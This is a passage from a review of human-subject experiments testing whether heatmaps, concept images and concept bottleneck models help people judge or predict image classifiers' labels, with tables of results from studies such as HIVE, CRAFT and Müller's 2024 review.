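Few experiments with real classifiers follow this procedure completely, and the tasks vary. In the most direct task, people see a photograph with the AI's label and judge whether the label is right. In other experiments, people see no label and predict whether the AI will classify the picture correctly, or which label it will assign. The least direct task is to decide whether the AI relies on something it shouldn't, such as the background. A heatmap can help with one task and be useless for another, because someone can learn which parts of an image the AI relies on without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

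### Accepting or rejecting a visible label

The closest test is in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). 320 lay people saw a photograph, the label that a network called ResNet-34 had given it, and the network's confidence in that label, then said whether the label was right. About half judged everyday pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Before each question, everyone read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of the category, which made unfamiliar words such as "lorikeet" less of an obstacle.

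For each collection, one group had only this information, and each of the other groups also saw one of four visual aids. Two were heatmaps of the classifier, made with Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best support the label. The third was a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate program with no access to the classifier. The fourth was a set of nearest neighbours, the three training pictures of the predicted category whose feature maps most resembled the photograph's.

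| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Right answers, ImageNet | Right answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it slightly, but not significantly, on dog breeds. Nearest neighbours gave the best result on ImageNet, but both they and Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the neighbours' mixed results to how the pictures look. If the network labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks. When the network confuses two similar dog breeds, the neighbours look so much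 like the dog in the photograph that a lay person can't see the difference.

These percentages come from an unusual mix of pictures. The network had labelled one third correctly and one third wrongly, and the researchers had altered the last third very slightly to make the network fail. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. All five groups did worse than that on dog breeds.

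Nguyen and colleagues also recalculated the results for unaltered pictures with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions, which means most labels were right. On ImageNet, people judged 84.8% of the labels correctly when they saw only the confidence score, and up to 88.8% when they also saw a map. This gain of up to four points does not show in the pooled figures.

Some of the gain may come from people being more willing to accept labels. Those who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except for those who saw the object map. Suppose a heatmap makes people accept an extra 5% of the correct labels and an extra 5% of the wrong ones. If 73% of the labels are correct, as they are for this network on ImageNet, people's accuracy rises by about 2 points. If only a third are correct, it falls by about 2 points.

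But this can't be the whole explanation, because people with the object map rejected more labels and still did better on natural pictures. Nguyen and colleagues compared every group with a simple rule that accepts any label in which the network is at least 55% confident. The groups with maps beat this rule by about 6 to 8 points, and the group with only the confidence score beat it by 4. The object map contains no information about why the network chose its label, so part of the benefit of a heatmap on natural pictures seems to come from drawing people's eyes to the main object, which any accurate way of marking the object could do.

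A heatmap that draws attention to the dog doesn't help someone who can't recognise the breed. On unaltered photographs of dogs, a similar confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse than the rule with or without a heatmap. Only the group shown nearest neighbours did better than the rule, at 82.9%.

Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision also took the ImageNet test. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, below the lay people who saw the same heatmaps, and the six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but their scores provide no evidence that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes its heatmaps more useful.

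### Judging the explanation when the label has no name

People looking at everyday pictures can ignore the heatmap and compare the label with the photograph. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, prevented this by hiding the category names. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single unnamed prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right.

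Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. Two were Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that scores small regions of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the scores used in the prediction. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are networks that explain a prediction with prototypes, which are patches from training pictures that the network has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph with ten prototypes per category, and ProtoTree goes through a series of yes-or-no checks for whether a prototype is present. In the table, d′ is a rough measure of discrimination calculated from the two averages in each row.

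| Explanation | Pictures | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

People accepted most of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. Prototypes were not consistently better than heatmaps. For birds, people accepted the smallest share of wrong predictions with ProtoPNet and the second largest with ProtoTree, although both methods use prototypes.

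Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. The experiment can't confirm this because every participant saw an explanation. They left out a group without explanations, reasoning that a photograph with an unnamed prediction contains nothing to judge. But people in such a group might also have accepted about 60% of the predictions, because they expect an AI to be right more often than not. The low d′ values are more informative, because they show that these explanations, on their own, did little to help people separate right predictions from wrong ones.

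A second task helps explain this result. Participants saw the explanations for four possible categories side by side and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM and birds, they picked the true category in 71.2% of cases when the network had been right, but only 26.4% when it had been wrong. They also had to say which category the network had predicted, and did so correctly in 69.2% of cases when it had been right and 53.6% when it had been wrong. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of the network's prediction, but almost none of the true category. When the network is right, its prediction is the true category, so people who have only identified the prediction appear to have recognised the right answer.

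*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that in *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues sorted the prototypes by category and hid the values that show how strongly each one matched. These networks decide by comparing prototypes across categories and using those values, so people who could see the whole calculation might have done better. The objection doesn't apply to the heatmaps.

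Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

### Predicting what the network will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs, without showing them the network's label. Participants first looked at 12 similar pictures and the network's results for them. The network had recognised the animal in six, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants saw heatmaps over these examples, but nobody saw one over the new photographs. Since participants could see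 for themselves whether the animal was there, predicting the network's answer amounted to predicting whether it would be right.

Participants' predictions were right 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without, a barely significant difference (p = .045). Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. The heatmaps don't explain this optimism, because the 67.3% includes people who saw none. The network's normal accuracy isn't 42.9%, since the researchers deliberately picked three successes and four failures for each animal. But half of the example pictures were also failures, so participants had good reason to expect more of them. They expected a right answer for 79.4% of the pictures the network got right and about 58% of those it got wrong, a d′ of about 0.6.

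The heatmaps also changed what people paid attention to. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Parts that a heatmap could mark, such as legs or the animal's outline, made up 83.9% of the list with heatmaps and 54.6% without. People with heatmaps mentioned the background and colours less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that heatmaps may distract people from properties of the whole picture, such as poor contrast, which can cause errors but have no location to highlight. They also found the heatmaps of missed animals nearly useless, because these usually had very little highlighting.

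Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, found a clearer example of distraction. Their 42 participants had experience with machine learning and compared two networks for detecting buses and trains. One was trained on correctly labelled pictures, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks with the wrong label, so it was really a car detector. For each of 12 pictures, participants chose which network was more likely to be right. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a single network's answer.

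Without heatmaps, people chose the better network in 67.8% of cases. Neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture, changed this significantly. The researchers also drew "oracle" heatmaps by simple rules, so that the difference between the two networks' maps always showed which network was better. People who saw these maps while choosing averaged 75.6%, which was not a significant improvement. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps while choosing averaged 48.9%, a drop that narrowly missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had set strictly because they were making many comparisons.

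In the blurring task, the network's answer didn't change if it had found no bus or train in the original picture. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern when they described the network, compared with three of the 24 people with real heatmaps. Im and colleagues had five to seven people in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The oracle result is still a warning for the decision theory of explanations, because the ideal observer would have scored 100% with maps that people could hardly use.

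### What 68 studies add up to

Müller's 2024 review covers 68 studies that measured people's performance with heatmaps from real networks. It excludes studies that used simulated AIs or only collected ratings of trust. Forty-seven of the 68 studies compared showing people heatmaps with giving them no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 55.3% of these, some harm in 29.8% and some null effect in 70.2%, as a study could show more than one kind of effect.

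The percentages add up to 155.3% because many studies found more than one of these outcomes. Of the 47 studies, 26 found a benefit, 14 found a harmful effect and 33 found a null effect, for a total of 73 outcomes. The dog breed experiment, for example, found no significant effect for Grad-CAM and a harmful effect for Extremal Perturbation. A study with a benefit in one condition out of six counts as much as one with a large benefit throughout, so developers can't use the percentages to estimate how likely a heatmap is to help. The evidence for the null effects also varies in quality. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, and a small study will often miss a real effect.

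Whether heatmaps help people depends more on the task than on how the heatmaps are made. Müller separates tasks about the picture, such as naming a bird's species, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer. Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help people with ordinary image classification. The few studies that found a benefit had compared people's accuracy with chance, or real highlights with random ones. Heatmaps did help people learn to classify images when used as feedback during training.

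Heatmaps showed more benefits in tasks about the AI, but not consistently. Five studies asked people to predict how accurate the AI would be at labelling pictures or answering questions about them. Heatmaps helped in two, made no difference in two and helped only with wrong answers in one. Someone who judges a visible label has to think about both the AI and the picture. Müller's sorting reflects this, as it puts the accept-or-reject task from *HIVE* under tasks about the AI and a very similar one by Nguyen and colleagues under tasks about the picture.

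The distinction matters because heatmaps tend to help in opposite cases in the two kinds of task. In tasks about the AI, they mostly help when the AI is wrong. This fits the theory of Yang and colleagues, since a heatmap in an odd place corrects people's assumption that the AI sees the picture as they do. When the AI is right, that assumption usually needs no correction. In tasks about the picture, heatmaps mostly help when the AI is right, because the highlight then leads people to the detail that settles the question, rather than to the wrong detail as it does when the AI is wrong.

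A rater checking railway labels for errors could experience both effects. Red over an empty platform would raise doubts, but red over an adult could draw the rater's eyes away from a child the AI had missed. One study in the review suggests that heatmaps can also lead people to misplace their trust, since those who saw them agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

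### Why heatmaps are best at revealing a bias

In Müller's review, heatmaps help people most consistently with detecting biases, where a person often needs to know only which part of the image the network used. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, the heatmap is red on the snow, and anyone can see that the network is wrongly relying on the background instead of the animal.

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), tested this case beside two harder ones in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new pictures, and they went through this cycle three times. Some saw heatmaps while they were studying, but nobody saw any during the tests, so people could do well only by learning a rule about the network. In the first task, a network told huskies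 from wolves by the background, and its answers were wrong for half of the pictures. The second task involved two families of leaves that lay people can't easily tell apart. In the third, a network often confused two species of fox from ImageNet. A control group saw maps of whatever was most eye-catching in the picture, regardless of the network. These are the averages over the three tests:

| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
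|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Colin and colleagues tested six highlighting methods. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points for huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad and two other methods gave smaller but significant improvements for leaves. None of the six helped with foxes, even though half of the pictures participants saw were misclassified and the purpose was to understand those errors.

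Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when they mark the same places for both categories. If they highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer learns that ears matter but not which shape of ear leads to which answer. To check this, they used software to estimate how similar the highlighted areas of the two categories look. The more similar the areas were, the less the heatmaps helped. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation comes from only three pairs of categories and depends heavily on the fox pair.

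Many mistakes in railway scenes would be more like the foxes than the wolves, because the highlight would be over a person whether the label was right or wrong.

Even a bias with its own location can escape notice if nobody is looking for it. In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were sound, while others had learned a shortcut that the researchers had planted in the training pictures. Half of the experiment's conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the classifiers with a shortcut:

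| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations tested, only the importance of named concepts led people to clearly reject the flawed classifier, and only when they had been given a warning. This explanation comes from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept such as "striped pattern" affects a category's score. Somebody has to think of the concept and supply examples of it first, so TCAV can confirm a suspected shortcut but can't uncover one that nobody suspects.

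Müller counts this study among those in which heatmaps helped, while Adebayo and colleagues doubt that they are useful. Both readings are defensible. Without a warning, people with heatmaps gave sound classifiers a median rating of 4 and flawed ones a 3, so they noticed some difference. But a 3 is noncommittal, and a company would probably not withdraw a classifier because of it.

Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues added a small text tag to pictures of dogs and measured how closely heatmaps matched an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The four methods they tested scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for a network that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for one that ignored it. A person who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little basis for telling the two networks apart.

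*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well different kinds of explanation can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified in advance, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But even if the explanations of a sound network and a flawed one differ measurably, a person might not notice the difference or know how to interpret it.

### Do people need a faithful heatmap?

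Developers usually rank methods by how faithful their heatmaps are. A common test deletes the highlighted pixels, starting with the most important ones, and records how quickly the network's score falls. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, methods that did well on this test did not help people more. For the wolves and the leaves, some of the least helpful methods were among the most faithful by this measure.

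A heatmap's overlap with the object is no better a guide to how people judge the label. Nguyen and colleagues tested three measures of overlap, and the highest correlation with how often people judged the label correctly was 0.22. In *HIVE*, overlap had almost no relation to how confident people were in a prediction. Müller's review describes several experiments in which deliberately distorted heatmaps made little difference. In one, people estimated the age of faces just as accurately with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones.

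Faithfulness may still matter, because in most of these tasks people could look at the picture and ignore the heatmap. The methods also differ in more than faithfulness, since some produce broad patches and others scattered dots. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by replacing photographs and real classifiers with curves and a simulated AI. Its 200 participants saw an irregular curve with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or B. They had to discover the rule, which was that a curve belonged to A if a certain stretch contained a peak and to B if it contained a valley. The rest of the curve was full of similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlight to know where to look.

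Baer and colleagues then shifted the highlight so that it covered all of the decisive stretch or only part of it. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer to 20 more without feedback:

| Share of the highlight on the decisive stretch | Right predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation that was 70% accurate helped people very little. Lowering the explanation's accuracy from 70% to 55% made no meaningful further difference, and the evidence is inconclusive on whether people did worse when it fell from 100% to 85%. If the pattern holds for photographs, small improvements to a poor heatmap may not help anyone until the heatmap is quite accurate.

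The averages combine two kinds of participants. With a perfect highlight, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed close to guessing. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights, nobody got more than 75% right. So people needed a faithful explanation to predict well in this task, but having one was not always enough. Only 12 of the 23 successful people could name the AI's rule when asked.

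People were also poor judges of whether they had understood the AI. In the group with 70% accuracy, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how it worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% accuracy and 59% in the group with perfect highlights. Participants' ratings of the explanation were related to their performance only when the highlight was perfect. If a company asks users whether its heatmaps are helpful, the answers may therefore be least reliable when the heatmaps are worst.

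How well a highlighting method works also depends on the kind of picture. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues hid everything except the areas a method had marked as most important and had people classify what was left. The areas marked by Grad-CAM made it easy to recognise indoor scenes and landscapes but not objects, while XRAI had the opposite strengths. The fragments that were easy for people were largely also easy for a network. This task tests whether the highlighted area contains enough to identify the picture, not whether people notice a wrong label. But the results suggest that a method that works well for single objects may be a poor choice for images of danger on a railway, where the danger depends on both the person and the track.

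### Older networks and newer models

All the photograph experiments above used convolutional networks, many of them designs from around 2015 such as ResNet and VGG16. Müller's literature search ended in February 2024, so we can't tell from its counts how well people do with the vision-language models of 2026. In newer experiments, Baer and colleagues used curves and a simulated AI. Ventura and colleagues used a real classifier, but asked participants for ratings instead of a decision to accept or reject each label.

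The percentages from older networks may not apply to newer ones, even if people read heatmaps the same way. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so raters get less practice at spotting them. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. For example, a newer model might no longer rely on snow to recognise wolves but still confuse two species of fox. Heatmaps are best at revealing flaws like the reliance on snow, and they didn't help people predict errors like the confusion between foxes.

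## Experiments on concept images from real classifiers

Heatmaps didn't help people predict how a network would label two similar species of fox. Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to show what the network responds to, which they think heatmaps leave out. If they are right, concept images should help with the tasks where heatmaps failed.

Researchers have tested both the unnamed snippets in a concept image and named concepts, such as "striped chest", which come with a score for how strongly the model detected them. Named concepts are easier to read, but someone has to supply them first, as with TCAV. In a concept bottleneck model, they are part of the network, which first predicts the named concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions alone.

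### Finding out what a network relies on

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the three prediction tasks that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps. CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions on the husky-and-wolf task and the leaf task, but not on the fox task, where knowing what the classifier detected, rather than just where, should matter most.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, ran similar tests with 465 people and could not reproduce CRAFT's success. They compared it with an older method, ACE, and with their own method, VisionLogic, which looks for the few units in the network's last layer that are enough to produce its answer. It then blurs parts of the picture until one of these units switches off, and draws a box around the part responsible. These are the average shares of right predictions over the three test rounds:

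| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

VisionLogic did significantly better than no explanation only for huskies and wolves. For otters and beavers, people without an explanation were already right 89% of the time, which left little room for improvement. No method helped for foxes.

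The poor result for CRAFT may be due to how Geng and colleagues presented it. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people in the original experiment saw CRAFT's concept images, either alone or with maps of where each concept appeared. Geng and colleagues instead showed the explanations from all three methods as boxes on the picture. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a box shows a location, so VisionLogic's success with huskies and wolves is mostly evidence that an accurate location helps when the network relies on the background. Grad-CAM had already helped in this way in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues also replaced the leaf dataset because it was no longer available, and each group had only 18 to 45 people.

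Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues found in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) that concept images can even be misleading. Their network classified computer-drawn animals made of blocks as either "Peekies", which have one pair of legs shifted towards the middle of the body, or "Stretchies", which have it shifted outwards. They also made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, but left background colour and posture unrelated to it.

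The researchers could change one feature at a time, so they knew which features the network relied on. Changing the position of the legs flipped its classification 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for shape. Changing the background flipped it 2.6% of the time, but in no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

Participants then had to say whether each of five features was relevant to the network. One group saw no explanation in the usual sense, only 50 pictures sorted into columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Another saw concept images with highlighted regions. A third saw pictures that changed step by step to push the network towards the other answer, which researchers call counterfactuals. Of the 240 participants, 192 remained after Sixt and colleagues removed those who had misunderstood the task or copied their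 answers. The table shows how many judged each feature correctly:

| Feature | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Concept images | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

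People with concept images scored much lower than the 50% expected from guessing or the 60% from calling every feature relevant. About 81% of them wrongly called the background relevant and 68% the posture, while fewer than half recognised any of the three features that mattered.

Sixt and colleagues expected concept images to do badly because colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture. If the whole animal is highlighted, the network could be using its colour, its shape or its posture. One participant had expected a highlight on just the legs and the end of the spine, but found that every image highlighted at least the whole animal. The concepts may also have been poor. Even the five that Sixt and colleagues chose for their link to the network's score correlated with it only weakly, at 0.21 to 0.34, so someone who read them perfectly might not have learned much.

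These differences help explain why CRAFT did well in one experiment and concept images did very badly in another. A snowy background occupies its own part of the picture, unlike an animal's colour, and a viewer can recognise the snow in a few snippets. The comparison group was also harder to beat in Sixt and colleagues' experiment, where people without an explanation could compare 50 pictures and see how certain the network was about each. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, that group studied 5 to 15 pictures per round and saw only the network's answers.

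Sorting pictures by the network's score takes almost no effort, so a concept image should have to be more useful than that. For example, a railway company could sort a few hundred photographs from "surely dangerous" to "surely not dangerous" and might notice that most pictures at one end come from the same shunting yard.

### Can people read the concepts?

Part of the problem may be that people can't tell what a concept image is supposed to show. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people. For each question, they saw a picture with a highlighted region and five concept images for the same category, and chose the concept image the region belonged to. The paper's method uses a separate program, the Segment Anything Model, to cut pictures into objects and parts, then groups these into concepts. People chose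 correctly 70.2% of the time with this method, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with another method, MCD. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

Participants found 50.3% of MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 45.7% of ACE's, but they matched fewer regions to the correct concept with MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a category look too much alike. Someone can recognise each of them as "part of a zebra" and still be unable to say how they differ. Concept images of people on tracks and people near tracks could easily cause the same problem.

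People can match similar pictures without knowing how the network works, so this test can only show that the concepts are readable. Readable concepts are still useful. For example, one of the new method's concepts for the category "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. A developer who recognises the hands can then test whether the network depends on them.

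Named concepts avoid the guessing, but Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that they depend heavily on the labelled pictures used to define them. The researchers explained the same scene classifier with two picture collections. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything and road with the second. A method that names individual units in the network gave very different names to 60 of 123 units, including one it named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Since the network was the same each time, at least one of the two explanations must describe it poorly.

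The concepts were also often harder for a network to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain. For the category "bathroom", the five most important concepts, including toilet and shower, were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to tick which concepts were present in a picture and to choose which of four scene categories the model had predicted. Each concept in the explanation had a weight, and the weights of the ticked concepts were added up. A comparison group saw ten example pictures per category instead.

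| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

They conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. The evidence for that limit is mostly people's stated preferences, with 82% choosing 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% choosing 64. Recognition already fell between 8 and 16 concepts, while people predicted the model's answer about equally well with 8 and with 32. Nobody tried the task with 64. For anyone designing an explanation, the more important result is probably that concepts took people longer than example pictures and were barely more useful.

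### Judging a label with named concepts

All of these tasks are about understanding the network. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concepts help people get the label right, and counted the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong. Their study is the closest match so far to the question of whether people can tell a correct decision from an incorrect one, though it used named concepts instead of snippets.

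In one of their two experiments, 342 people without special knowledge of birds decided whether each of ten photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The model first detected six features, such as a striped chest or a white throat, and gave each a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). It then multiplied the values by fixed weights and added them up:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

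A score of zero or more meant "Savannah". As an example with invented numbers and only two features, suppose a striped chest has a weight of 2 and a warm-coloured chest has a weight of −1. The model fails to detect the stripes on a Savannah sparrow, giving the striped chest a value of −0.5 and the warm colour a value of −0.4. The score is −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the label is wrong. A person who sees the stripes can click on that feature to set it to 1, which raises the score to 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 and changes the label to "Savannah".

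This kind of explanation is faithful in one respect, because the label follows from the six values. But the value for "striped chest" is not guaranteed to come from the stripes. The screen also reduced each value to a blue box if the feature was detected and a grey box if it wasn't, so the same pattern of boxes could appear with either label.

Participants were shown one of four things: no AI output, the model's label alone, the label with the six boxes, or the label with boxes they could click. The model correctly classified eight of the ten pictures each person saw. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the other two figures in the row, so rounding could shift them by four or five points.

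| What people saw | All pictures | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and clickable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Both groups with concepts were significantly more accurate overall than people without an AI, but the group with only the label was not. Neither group with concepts differed significantly from the label-only group.

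The last two columns show that people who saw the label agreed with the model more often when it was right, and apparently also when it was wrong. These answers give a rough d′ of 1.1 for people without the AI, if their answers count as agreeing or disagreeing with a label they never saw. It is 1.2 with the label, 1.3 with the concepts and 1.5 with clickable concepts. The label alone therefore seems to have raised accuracy by making people follow a model that was more accurate than they were, while hardly improving their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. Clickable concepts may have improved that ability a little. But each person saw only two wrong labels, drawn from a pool of four photographs, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on those pictures.

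The other experiment, in which 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, gave a different result. Some people saw only the model's label, while others also saw concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Overall accuracy was nearly the same with the label alone (81%) as with the label and concepts (83%). When the model was wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. A safety assessor would want this kind of improvement, but the difference is only just significant (p = .047).

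Bogani and colleagues recommend using concepts that are as objective as possible, but their own results make this less obvious. Two of the researchers agreed on 90% of the concepts in the bird photographs but only 74% of those in the emails, yet it was with the emails that concepts significantly helped people resist a wrong label. This may be because people already know what a suspicious email looks like and can therefore judge whether the model's reasons make sense, as the theory of Chen and colleagues would predict. Most people don't know whether a white throat matters in a sparrow. Railway scenes are more like the emails in this respect.

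### Who clicks, and what it does for trust

People mostly used the clickable boxes sensibly. On the bird photographs, they changed 33% of the features that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. They were right about 88% of the pictures where they changed something and 79% of the others. With emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

About a third of the participants who could click never did. Without them, accuracy on birds in the clickable group rises to 86%, which is significantly better than with the label alone (p = .049). The comparison is unfair because people who click probably also try harder, and the label-only group still includes people who try less. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding non-clickers produced no comparable gain on emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because extra effort may help more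 with unfamiliar birds than with familiar emails.

The people who clicked agreed less than the label-only group that the model could do the task better than a human novice, with a median of 4 against 5 on a seven-point scale for birds. The other trust ratings showed no significant differences. The people who clicked benefited most from the model, but perhaps rated its ability slightly lower because they had looked more closely at its mistakes.

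### Wrong concepts beside a correct label

A model can detect a feature wrongly and still give the right label, because the other features outweigh the error. Bogani and colleagues checked whether such errors made people doubt the classification. They counted the wrongly detected features in each bird photograph that the model had labelled correctly. The counts ranged from zero to two.

Among people who could see the concepts but not change them, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of accepting the correct label by an estimated 0.72. For example, if 90% of people accepted a correct label with no wrong concepts, about 87% would accept it with one. Wrong concepts had no such effect among people who could change them, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = .042).

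However, the effect in the first group was not significant by itself (p = .415), and the data are compatible with anything from a strong deterrent to a moderate encouragement. The number of errors is fixed for each photograph, and there were only 16 photographs, so its effect is hard to separate from that of whatever else made a bird difficult. Bogani and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. It suggests that being able to correct a mistake keeps people from counting it against the label, but the evidence that they would otherwise do so is weak.

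If the effect is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that people misunderstood what they saw. Someone who can't identify sparrows but notices that the model missed a striped chest has good reason to trust its label less. The label happens to be correct in this case, so the person is wrong, like a rater who rejects a correct "not dangerous" label because the concept image shows backpacks.

### Adding heatmaps to concepts

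*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of highlights and concepts together with a real classifier. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology were asked to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. Each saw ten photographs, along with the model's label and its scores for 22 named concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". They could change these scores with sliders. Half also saw heatmaps.

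Experts without heatmaps were right 75.0% of the time, and experts with heatmaps 81.7%. Each group gave only 60 answers, so the difference amounts to four answers. The p value is 0.09 in a one-tailed test, which assumes that heatmaps can't do harm, and would be about twice as high in a two-tailed test. All the experts saw concepts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the concepts helped.

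Furby and colleagues found signs of over-trust. When the experts did not move a slider, they agreed with the model's label 82% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the photographs. When they moved one, they agreed with the model's original label 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that using the sliders brings trust into line with the model's accuracy.

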